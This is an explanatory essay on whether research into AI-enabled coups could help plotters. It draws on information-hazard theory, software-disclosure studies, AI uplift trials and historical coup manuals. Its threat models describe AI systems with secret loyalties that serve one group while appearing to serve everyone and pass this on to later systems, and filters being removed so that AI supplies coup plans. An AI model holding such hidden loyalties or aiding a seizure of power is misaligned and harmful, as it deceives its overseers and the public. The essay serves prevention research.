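# Backfire risks of research on AI-enabled coups and entrenchment

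## How could work against AI-enabled coups do harm?

An AI-enabled coup is a small group's illegitimate seizure of state power, made possible by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has carried one out. A small community of researchers studies how one might come about and how governments and AI companies could prevent it. Some of them worry that this work could backfire by increasing the risk of a coup. An analysis of how a small group might take over a country helps people guard against a takeover, but it might also help a group plan one.

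### Coups, self-coups and entrenchment

In a classic coup, soldiers or other elites seize power by using or threatening force. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Some needed very little force. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a problem profile Hadshar wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Such small forces win when everyone else stands aside, either because the plotters have persuaded other units that resistance is hopeless or because they have left them too confused to resist together. A coup therefore depends on the help of some people and the inaction of many more. Plotters almost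 never get either in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

A self-coup occurs when a leader who took office legally extends their power illegally, for instance by dissolving the legislature. Forethought calls this an "executive coup" and places it at the far end of backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on the office. 80,000 Hours admits that the line between backsliding and a self-coup is blurry and political. This makes the subject awkward to research in public, because calling something a self-coup means accusing a sitting leader, who usually has millions of supporters.

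Entrenchment is the process by which people who already hold power make themselves very hard to remove. It can happen legally and gradually. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies running those systems. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment out of public view. Researchers call entrenchment that may be permanent "lock-in".

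Either route could end in extreme power concentration, where a handful of people make the decisions that matter without effective checks. A coup in one country would not be enough to produce this, since no government today controls every important decision in the world. Hadshar expects many seizures of power to follow a long, messy process that has already changed the institutions involved.

AI could make such a regime last because the usual ways of ending one would stop working. Strikes and uprisings would have little force if machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died, and a single dominant power would have no foreign rival to defeat it. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything lasts forever, but thinks such a regime would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

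Coup-proofing means protecting against a coup, but the term is used in two senses that are easy to confuse. Political scientists often use it for measures rulers take to protect themselves, such as splitting the army into rival forces that watch each other. AI researchers mostly use it for measures that protect the constitutional order, including against the ruler. A president who wants AI-controlled weapons to obey only the presidency could correctly call that policy coup-proofing in the first sense.

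### What advanced AI would change

Forethought identifies three risk factors, each of which would make people seeking power less dependent on others' cooperation. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and a head of state gets them to put personal orders ahead of the law, no one would be left who could refuse those orders. The second is secret loyalty, where AI systems serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. They could pass this loyalty on to the later systems they help to build, some of which might end up in a government or an army. The third is that a few people, most likely company executives or senior officials, could gain exclusive access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's in fields such as strategy, persuasion and cyber offence. The factors reinforce one another, since exclusive access would make a secret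 loyalty easier to hide. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this required AI much more capable than the systems of that time. The two kinds of loyalty would matter most once governments and armies had handed important work to AI.

### The work, and the few people who do it

Research on the problem starts with threat modelling, which means working out who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Most of the remaining work tries to block those steps. Technical researchers develop ways to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, tighten security inside AI companies, and train AI to follow the law. Lawyers and policy analysts draft rules for how states may use AI, such as how many people must approve an order to a large group of autonomous weapons. Advocates then try to get companies and governments to adopt these measures. They also try to build wide agreement that no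 small group should be able to use AI to take power.

Very few people do this work. In its 2025 profile, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen, at a handful of organisations, and even fewer who worked on it full time. As of September that year, it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. More public funding has followed. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered grants of typically $100,000 to $2 million a year in twelve areas, ranging from secret loyalties and mass surveillance to the economics of a world in which AI has taken over much human work. Longview still thought that too few people worked on the problem directly, and wanted to fund recruitment and training too.

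Research on AI-enabled coups is a small field, so newcomers have plenty of room to be useful, but few colleagues can catch a dangerous idea or a badly chosen phrase before it reaches the public. Longview Philanthropy asked applicants to explain how others could misuse their results and whether their project might worsen other extreme risks, such as AI systems seeking power for themselves.

### The argument that it could backfire

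The case for caution, as 80,000 Hours states it, is that anything that draws public attention to the danger of concentrated power also draws the attention of people who want power, and this could lead to several kinds of harm.

Work against AI-enabled coups could do harm by galvanising opponents. People who stand to gain from concentrated power are mostly powerful already, and they have little reason to organise until somebody proposes to limit them. Once there is a campaign for a particular safeguard, they can see what they would lose, and they may defeat the safeguard before it has enough supporters to survive. The subject can also become partisan. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that fiery writing could lead people to oppose safeguards simply because they saw them as left-wing or right-wing, which would break up the broad coalition that prevention requires. Hadshar had first drafted the profile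 as one about AI-enabled coups, and chose a duller title partly for this reason. In either case, the work could prevent a protection that quieter work might have won, even if it teaches nobody how to stage a coup.

Publication could also give power-seekers ideas, if the work reaches someone able to use it and tells them something they did not know. Hadshar, who is not a technical researcher, doubts that someone without a technical background would notice a clever technical route that the head of an AI company had overlooked. But the leader of a country with little AI might well learn something from a non-specialist.

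Warnings that everyone is trying to take power could set off a contest among people who had no ambition to rule, even if the warnings reveal nothing new about methods. Two factions might both prefer living under the constitution to fighting for control. But if one comes to believe that the other is about to consolidate its position, it might move first, because whoever moves second may never get another chance. Its rival would then conclude that its own fears were justified.

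Warnings about AI-enabled coups could start a scramble for power or build support for safeguards, depending on what readers take from them. Forethought hopes for the second response. It argues that because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have reason to support protections that bind all of them, and that a consensus formed early would let them keep one another in check. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the uncertainty. A leader who can already see that they will have the lead in AI has much less to fear from a world without safeguards. Building a consensus also carries a risk, because it requires many people to know about the danger and to know that others know, and the publicity needed for that might start a scramble.

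Even a safeguard that works as intended may only shift the risk of a power grab from one group to another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which could make it harder for company executives to seize power but easier for government officials. Whether the total risk falls depends on how likely each group is to attempt it and on what else restrains the officials.

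The work could also handicap democracies, a worry absent from the 80,000 Hours list. A safeguard binds only the states that adopt it. If democracies limit how their armies and agencies use AI while autocracies do not, the autocracies may gain ground, and power could become more concentrated worldwide. The field's own priorities lend this worry some support. Forethought wrote its remedies for democratic nations and acknowledges that strict rules could greatly reduce productivity. Longview Philanthropy planned to focus its work on government AI on democratic countries, because influencing authoritarian governments "seems much less tractable", and in a separate part of the programme it wanted democracies to keep well ahead of authoritarian rivals in computing power. These two aims can conflict if a safeguard slows a state down, but some safeguards, such as a rule that AI must not serve the ruling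 party's interests, seem to have almost no military downside.

Detailed threat modelling is the kind of work most likely to give a plotter ideas, while 80,000 Hours considers audits and transparency rules harder to misuse. But researchers still need threat modelling, because safeguards designed without it may protect against methods that no plotter would use.

80,000 Hours calls prevention "a bit of a minefield" and thinks that most people should, for now, keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It also ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, and tells people who are well placed to work on it that this is probably their best option. It lists possible harms from such work but gives no example of any occurring and no estimate of how likely they are.

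### A break-even test

That a piece of work could backfire settles very little, because the same is true of almost any useful warning. The work is worth doing if the risk it removes exceeds the risk it adds. For publication, the risk it adds by giving someone ideas is a product:

added risk = (chance that the work reaches someone able to act) × (chance that it is new to them) × (rise in their chance of success if it is new)

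An idea that has been in libraries for decades is still "new to them" if the reader, say a general, has never come across it. The "chance of success" covers every step from deciding to try to holding power, so a text that only tempts someone into an attempt also counts. If several people could act, the calculation applies to each of them and the results are added together.

The following numbers are invented, purely to show the arithmetic. An article on coup risk has a 30 per cent chance of reaching an official with the means to attempt a coup. There is a 5 per cent chance that it contains something this official did not know. If it does, the official's chance of successfully seizing power goes up by 2 percentage points. Then:

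0.30 × 0.05 × 2 percentage points = 0.03 percentage points

Suppose the article also prompts a reform that lowers the risk of a coup by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is then a little over three times the harm, so the article passes. The table gives the value of each input at which harm and benefit would be equal if the other inputs stayed fixed.

| Input | Invented value | Break-even value |
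|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching someone able to act | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Chance that the work is new to them | 0.05 | about 0.17 |
| Rise in their chance of success | 2 points | about 6.7 points |
| Risk removed by the work | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |

The first three inputs multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the added risk, but some estimates could be further off than others. Reach matters least in this example, because even if the article were certain to reach the official, the harm would only equal the benefit. Novelty matters most. The verdict changes if the chance that the article is new to the official is one in six instead of one in twenty, and an honest author could easily confuse those two figures. If the article were certain to be new, the added risk would be 0.6 points, six times the benefit. The rise in the chance of success would have to be about seven points to change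 the verdict, and a general discussion, unlike a working plan, is unlikely to help anyone that much.

In practice the two would probably rise together, since a text specific enough to tell a well-informed official something new is more likely to be specific enough to help. If novelty is 0.20 and the rise is 5 points, neither of which seems an extreme change by itself, the added risk is 0.3 points, three times the benefit.

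Estimates of the risk removed need the same suspicion, because authors tend to overestimate how useful their work is. If the reform had only a one in four chance of happening, the expected benefit would be 0.025 points and the article would narrowly fail.

The product covers only the danger of giving someone ideas. A scramble, a backlash or a shift of power between groups can happen without any reader learning a method, so those harms are counted separately and added to it. The calculation is simpler for a safeguard that shifts danger from one group to another. If oversight cut the executives' chance of seizing power by 0.5 points and raised the officials' chance by 0.2 (again, invented figures), it would reduce the overall risk by 0.3 points. If the figures were reversed, it would increase the overall risk by 0.3 points, even though the executives would be less dangerous than before.

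## When does writing about a danger help those who would cause it?

Researchers in computer security and biosecurity were debating dangerous publications long before anyone studied AI-enabled coups, and they have measured some of the quantities that are guesses in the break-even test. Publication helps attackers in some fields and defenders in others, depending largely on how quickly someone can fix the weakness.

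### How true information can do harm

Most discussions of the problem take their terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper does not cover propaganda and other falsehoods, though they also do harm. Many of its examples come from weapons and business, but the main kinds of hazard all have counterparts in politics.

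| Hazard | What does the harm | Political example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The guard rota of a presidential palace |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The thought that a president could cancel an election by declaring an emergency |
| Attention hazard | Pointing to an idea or fact that is already public | A newspaper article about a forgotten emergency-powers law |
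| Template hazard | An example that others imitate | A popular leader who tames the courts and stays in office |
| Signalling hazard | What an act or statement reveals about the person behind it | A scholar who warns of a coup and so looks like an enemy of the government |

Attention hazards matter most for research on coups, because much of it draws on public material. Bostrom thinks that repeating what is already in print can still be dangerous. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm to find one that works. Experts who publish a list of their country's worst weaknesses do much of that searching for the attacker, and the list is more useful if their judgement is good.

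Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Someone who notices that information is being concealed may conclude that it is valuable. Signalling hazards do a different kind of damage, because able scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks or looks partisan and leave it to people who care less about their reputations.

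In the paper, Bostrom does not estimate how common any of these harms are. He says only that one "likes to believe" that studying a risk tends to reduce it.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known example of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

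The memo came to light by luck, after Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100 in late 2001. According to ArtsJournal (2004), thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, and the desktop machine, which Zawahiri had used more than anyone else, held nearly a thousand documents. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that an American intelligence official confirmed al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer. Cullison quoted the memo in *The Atlantic* in September 2004. *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* (2009), by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, takes its text of the memo from that article.

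The memo seems to be genuine, but Zawahiri may have been wrong about what prompted al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. In 1998, the year before the memo, Bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning Zawahiri had in mind may have come from William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Most likely, Western warnings steered an organisation that already wanted weapons of mass destruction towards biological ones.

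Zawahiri and Atif started their programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a lethal strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree took over and worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in late 2001. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help.

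Other accounts suggest the programme was more successful, though it never produced an attack. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, believed that al-Qaeda had built its laboratory and acquired deadly anthrax before September 2001, according to the Deccan Herald. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first thought.

If Zawahiri was right about the warnings, they changed what al-Qaeda attempted without giving it the means to succeed. Above all, it lacked skilled people. Zawahiri recognized this, writing in the same message that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way forward.

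### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

Someone who discovers a security flaw in a computer program can tell only its maker or tell everyone. Telling everyone lets users protect themselves and pressures the maker to release a repair, called a patch, but attackers also learn where to look.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how attackers respond to the disclosure of security flaws. They used records from 14 "honeypots", which are computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic reaching them is suspect. The records covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers matched the traffic to 328 flaws picked at random from a public database, and noted whether each flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with one. They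 compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next.

Publishing a flaw added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw seemed to add 0.25, though that figure could easily be due to chance. An increase would make sense, because attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version, and many users are slow to install it. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was announced with a patch, and 40 days after one was announced without a patch.

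These numbers are less reliable than they look. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons, but all of it comes from the first three, each of which has a margin of error about as large as the effect. With another method in the same paper, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 attacks a day. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they record attempts, not damage.

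*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. It found that immediate disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more targets, but slightly reduced the total number of attacks.

Disclosure also speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that software makers release patches earlier when a flaw becomes public.

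Publishing a flaw reduces the total number of attacks if it shortens the time the flaw stays open by a larger factor than it raises the rate of attack. Suppose a secret flaw would attract one attack a day and stay open for 300 days, for a total of 300 attacks. If publication triples the rate, the total falls only if the maker repairs the flaw in under 100 days.

### When knowledge favours the attacker

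In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 and held back the full version because it feared misuse. Critics replied, using arguments from computer security, that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments hold outside computer security.

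In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a publication helps attackers only if they would not have got the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it. Very capable attackers can discover it themselves and incapable ones cannot use it, so the danger comes from people in between, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight may help a strong team that had narrowly missed it, while a finished tool helps people who could not have built one.

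Publishing information about a danger helps defenders if they could not have found the information on their own and can turn it into a remedy. The remedy must also be affordable and reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can protect every user by changing one piece of code, but other remedies require millions of people to change their habits.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each researcher could use the others as an excuse to publish. This problem is related to the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone.

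Software does well on these tests because makers can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Nuclear engineering does worst, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter.

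Shevlane and Dafoe worry that much misuse of AI exploits social habits, which are even harder to change than locks. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. This worked because people trust familiar voices, a habit few would want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

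The framework does not weight its factors, so two careful people could apply it to the same article and disagree. It also covers only deliberate misuse, leaving out instability between rivals and therefore the danger that a warning starts a scramble for power. Nor does it cover the wider benefits of openness, such as being able to hold AI laboratories to account.

### How far does information take a beginner?

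Al-Qaeda's failure and the Goldilocks zone both suggest that knowing what to do may be a small part of doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that tested this. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody received instructions for the tasks, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

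Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result, completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

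Experts had expected a much larger effect. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed before the results came out had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Forecasters also doubted that better laboratory skills would lead directly to disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought the risk of a human-caused outbreak would only about double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

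The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It tested beginners, who may not notice when a model is wrong, and it supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Later trials may have the same problem, because thorough studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles, as one of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

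AI helped much more when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Information and advice seem to help most where little physical work remains.

A plan alone is of limited help in a traditional coup, because the hard part is winning people's cooperation. If AI reduced the need for that cooperation, a good plan might be more useful.

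### Political weaknesses and powerful readers

Political institutions take much longer to repair than software. A legislature may take years to close a legal loophole, and every country has to close its own. Suppose a country would take six years to close one if only specialists discussed it, and five if newspapers did. Six years is a fifth longer than five, so publicity would reduce the total risk only if it raised the yearly chance of abuse by less than a fifth. But if nobody would ever close the loophole without publicity, even a large temporary increase in risk could be worth accepting.

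Researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker before they warn the public. This works because the maker normally wants to fix the flaw. In politics, the people with the authority to close a loophole may be the ones most likely to exploit it, so a private warning to the government could give them the idea. The same is true of a private warning to an AI company's executives.

Some political safeguards require little more than public knowledge. Soldiers and officials are less likely to stand aside during an illegal takeover if they recognise it as illegal and expect their colleagues to recognise it too. An article that teaches them how to recognise one does some good as soon as they read it, before any legislature acts. This defence would weaken as machines replaced the people who might refuse to cooperate.

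The most dangerous readers also differ from the people in these studies. Honeypots mostly record indiscriminate attacks, and Hong and colleagues tested beginners, whereas a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company has expert staff. Such a leader could discover most technical methods without outside help, and coup manuals have been on sale for decades. The most powerful readers are therefore above the Goldilocks zone for most of what an outside researcher could publish.

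An article about AI-enabled coups could be an attention hazard even if it contained no new method, because it could prompt powerful people to consider seizing power. Unlike al-Qaeda, which had the motive for a biological attack but lacked the means, a general or an executive may have the means to seize power and never have seriously thought of using them. Less powerful readers, such as the leader of a country with little AI expertise, also matter, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable.

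## Would a published scenario help someone seize power with AI?

Books on how to stage a coup have been on sale since at least 1931. Two became famous, and what their readers did with them is the closest thing to a test of whether published methods help people seize power.

### Two coup manuals and their readers

Curzio Malaparte, an Italian journalist, published *Technique du coup d'État* in Paris in 1931. He argued that seizing a modern state had become a technical problem, which a small trained group could solve whatever the country's political situation. His model was the Bolshevik takeover of Russia in 1917. In his account, as de Diego (2017) summarises it, Leon Trotsky used barely a thousand men to take over the services that kept the capital running, and ignored the government's buildings at first. Bernardini (2012) explains that Malaparte thought the method would have worked just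 as well in Berlin or London, because governments everywhere still treated insurrection as a job for the police.

Malaparte later presented the book as a warning to democracies. He called it dangerous "in the hands of the enemies of liberty" but precious to the statesmen who had to defend liberty, according to Sicilia Bellissima (2023), an Italian website. In a 1948 preface he also said he hated the book and blamed it for his years of prison and exile. De Diego doubts his motives, since in 1931 Malaparte was still hoping Mussolini would make him an ambassador. De Diego also considers the book more of a literary feat than a rigorous manual. Mussolini let the Italian press review it but would not let anyone publish it in Italy.

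One of Malaparte's cases counts against his theory. In the Kapp putsch of March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin within hours. The government fled and called a general strike, and the soldiers shed blood trying to force people back to work, but failed. Malaparte blamed the rebels for forgetting the power stations and the railways, but a simpler explanation is that too many people refused to cooperate.

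The best story about someone using Malaparte's book is only an anecdote. *The Exorbitance of Evil*, an essay from the Volksbühne theatre in Berlin, took it from a 2013 magazine article. Fidel Castro supposedly read the book in a Cuban prison in 1953, then lent it to Hugo Chávez during the 2002 coup in Venezuela, which Chávez survived in under 47 hours. The loan is hard to believe, because the plotters held Chávez prisoner for most of that time.

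The evidence is better for a handbook that the strategist Edward Luttwak first published in 1968. In the preface to its revised edition, *Coup d'État* (2016), Luttwak describes what happened to Mohammad Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister and its most powerful man after the king. On 16 August 1972, four air force jets, reportedly acting on Oufkir's orders, fired on the airliner carrying King Hassan II. The king landed safely, loyal troops arrested hundreds of people, and Oufkir died of several gunshot wounds the same day. A heavily annotated, bloodstained copy of the handbook's French edition lay on the desk in his study.

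Luttwak calls this firm evidence, though he does not say who searched the study. The evidence shows that Oufkir read the book carefully, but not that he got the idea or the plan from it. Shooting down a king is also very different from what Luttwak calls the essence of a coup, a form of politics in which guns aid persuasion and heavy use of them usually means failure.

The other claims are weaker. Luttwak says people have told him "from time to time" that the handbook guided one coup or another. He also says its use "has been documented" in two successive coups in the Philippines, but does not say which coups or who documented it. If the 1986 revolt against Ferdinand Marcos was one of them, the plotters' plan did not decide the outcome. The Christian Science Monitor reported that their first plan leaked, that they switched to another, and that crowds then played the decisive role in defeating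 Marcos's counter-attacks.

In the same preface, Luttwak denies that he meant to write a genuine do-it-yourself manual. He says he wanted to explain politics in newly independent states, about which Western intellectuals were far too hopeful. Security officials from more than one country have told him that they used the book too, to protect their rulers.

Two famous manuals have only one well-attested user among plotters, and he failed. This record offers limited reassurance, because investigators search the homes of plotters who fail, while those who succeed have no reason to disclose that they used a manual.

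### Why soldiers back the side they expect to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers one explanation of why a plan is worth so little by itself. For his book *Seizing Power*, he studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to the definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most try to end up on the winning side. They have to guess which side that is, with little information and at great personal risk, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out.

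A simple rule captures the choice. Let *p* be the probability that a soldier gives to the coup's success, *L* the cost of having joined a coup that fails, and *W* the cost of having opposed one that succeeds. If nothing else matters to the soldier, joining is the better choice when:

p > L / (L + W)

Suppose that *L* is 6 and *W* is 2. These figures are invented, but *L* is larger because a failed mutiny usually brings the harsher punishment. The soldier joins only if the coup seems at least 75 per cent likely to succeed, which depends on other soldiers who are making the same calculation. If they all expect the coup to fail, nobody joins and it fails, but if they all expect it to succeed, everybody joins and it succeeds. This can happen even if the soldiers' private opinions of the government are the same in both cases.

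In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the subject, describes how plotters with a tenth of the army could win by making it look as if most of the army supports them. The other soldiers may dislike the new leader, but they cannot safely meet to find out that they agree.

Loyalty to the constitution raises the threshold. If a soldier also counts breaking the law as a loss of *D*, the threshold becomes (L + D) / (L + W), which is 87.5 per cent with the same figures and a *D* of 1. Once *D* is larger than *W*, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent, and the soldier will refuse to join even a coup that is certain to succeed. A handbook would therefore pose little danger to a mature democracy in which most officers feel this way.

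A plotter can learn this logic from a text, and the reviewer for Good Authority wrote that Singh's findings "would save potential coup-makers a lot of trouble". But a text cannot reveal which colonel is wavering this month, make that colonel trust the plotter, or make an announcement of victory believable on the day. Published advice also goes out of date. Luttwak had to revise the handbook partly because seizing the national radio station, once a standard step, achieves little in a country with a dozen broadcasters and social media.

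Published work can also change bystanders' *p*. Soldiers who know that plotters exaggerate their support will give less weight to a claim of victory. But an article that describes AI-enabled coups as unstoppable could help the plotters by raising *p*. A soldier with a threshold of 75 per cent would refuse to join a coup he thought had a 60 per cent chance, but would join if his reading raised that estimate to 80. Researchers who want their warnings to sound urgent have a reason to exaggerate a coup's chance of success.

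### What changes when machines replace soldiers

AI-controlled forces would act on the instructions and loyalties their developers and commanders had given them, not on a guess about who was going to win. The decisive contest would then be over whose orders the systems would obey, and it would be settled months or years before the coup. Malaparte was exaggerating in 1931 when he called insurrection a machine that only technicians could start or stop, but that could be a fair description of a coup in a heavily automated state.

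Some of Singh's logic would still apply. Davidson argues that a plotter would not need the loyalty of every AI system. It could be enough for a tenth of them to be secretly loyal and the rest to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Inaction would help whoever moved first, though designers might think of it as the neutral choice for a machine in a crisis.

Automation could also remove a check that applies after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to return power to a more democratic one because so many people were unwilling to work with it.

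In a heavily automated state, then, a plotter would need less skill at bluffing but would need control over very capable AI that others had already put to work in important places. An article can point out that this control matters but cannot provide it.

### What four kinds of reader lack

To seize power, a person needs the idea, the means (such as troops or capable AI) and an opportunity (a time when others cannot or will not resist). Readers of a published scenario differ in which of these they lack.

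| Reader | Idea | Means | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a frontier AI company | Probably has it | Controls very capable AI, but no army or police | Lacks it until the state depends on the company's systems |
| Head of state of a leading AI power | Knows about self-coups, but may not have thought about AI's part in one | Commands an army that could refuse illegal orders | Lacks it while people still do the essential work |
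| Ruler of a weaker state | Wants to stay in power, but may know little about AI | Commands the security forces, but has to get AI from others | Often has it already, because few institutions can object |
| Military officer | Knows about coups, but may know little about AI | Commands some troops | Needs a crisis or a gap in oversight |

Hadshar doubts that an outsider could teach the head of an AI company anything technical, and that seems right. But such a person would also need to understand how soldiers and judges behave in a crisis. Someone who has spent a career building software may know nothing about this, and a political scientist could teach them a good deal. Most of that material has been in libraries for decades, so a new article would add little. An analysis that combines the technical and political knowledge would help them most, and researchers studying AI-enabled coups try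 to produce that kind of analysis.

The head of state of a leading AI power already has advisers on both subjects, and the obstacle to seizing power is other people, who may refuse to help. Davidson notes that Donald Trump met resistance from the American military when he wanted its help in deterring protests. He also thinks it might be entirely legal, under current American law, to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. A published warning could alert a president who had never thought about this that a routine procurement decision would one day matter enormously. However, a president could also hear this privately from one aide, and can act on it almost alone, while hundreds of legislators would need to understand the problem to change the law. They are much less likely to understand it if nobody publishes anything.

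Hadshar thinks rulers of weaker states are the readers who might learn something from an outsider. They may already control the courts and the army, and lack only an understanding of what AI could do for them. A clear, non-technical account could keep such a ruler from wasting money on the wrong systems. The harm would mostly be limited to one country, since a ruler who rents AI from abroad could not dominate the world. But that limit would not help the people of that country, and several rulers could read the same article. The next section considers whether such regimes study analyses written about them.

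Some officers may plot a coup, but many more will have to decide whether to go along with one. For those who do plot, the right circumstances matter more than a book. Luttwak attributes Chun Doo Hwan's seizure of power in South Korea, after the president's assassination, to a reorganisation of the military's security services two years earlier. The army, navy and air force had each had their own, but the United States pressed for a merger to improve coordination against North Korea. Chun ended up commanding the merged service, with nobody to restrain him.

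An article on how to recognise an illegal takeover would do more good than harm among officers if many of them read it. It needs a large readership because soldiers must expect their colleagues to refuse to take part before they will refuse themselves. But a single determined reader could misuse it, and would find even an obscure paper, so the worst case is a detailed study that only specialists and plotters read.

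### Would AI supply the plan anyway?

Anyone can now ask an AI system for strategic advice, and a leader might get a better plan from one than from any publication. The system could adapt the plan to a particular country, answer questions and correct mistakes. Safety filters might stop an ordinary user, but the head of an AI company, or a government with its own models, could have them removed. An executive would also take less risk by asking a private AI system than by hiring an expert on coups, who might tell others.

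If this is right, publication can do less harm. The verdict in the earlier break-even example depended most on the chance that an article is new to a powerful reader. If that chance would be 20 per cent without AI, and an AI system would have given the reader the same material in three out of four such cases, the chance that the article makes a difference falls to 5 per cent. The added risk then falls by three-quarters.

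That reasoning applies only to readers who are already asking AI for a plan. As AI becomes more capable, a plotter gains less from published details, and more of the remaining danger comes from the attention hazard of prompting somebody to ask. AI systems can also find and use published work, so a good article could improve the plan they give to somebody who has never heard of the article.

Defenders can use AI too, which weakens one argument for publishing, because a legislator's staff could ask it to analyze their country's weaknesses without waiting for a think tank. But resistance depends on shared knowledge, which a private answer can't create, so defenders still need a public document even though a plotter doesn't.

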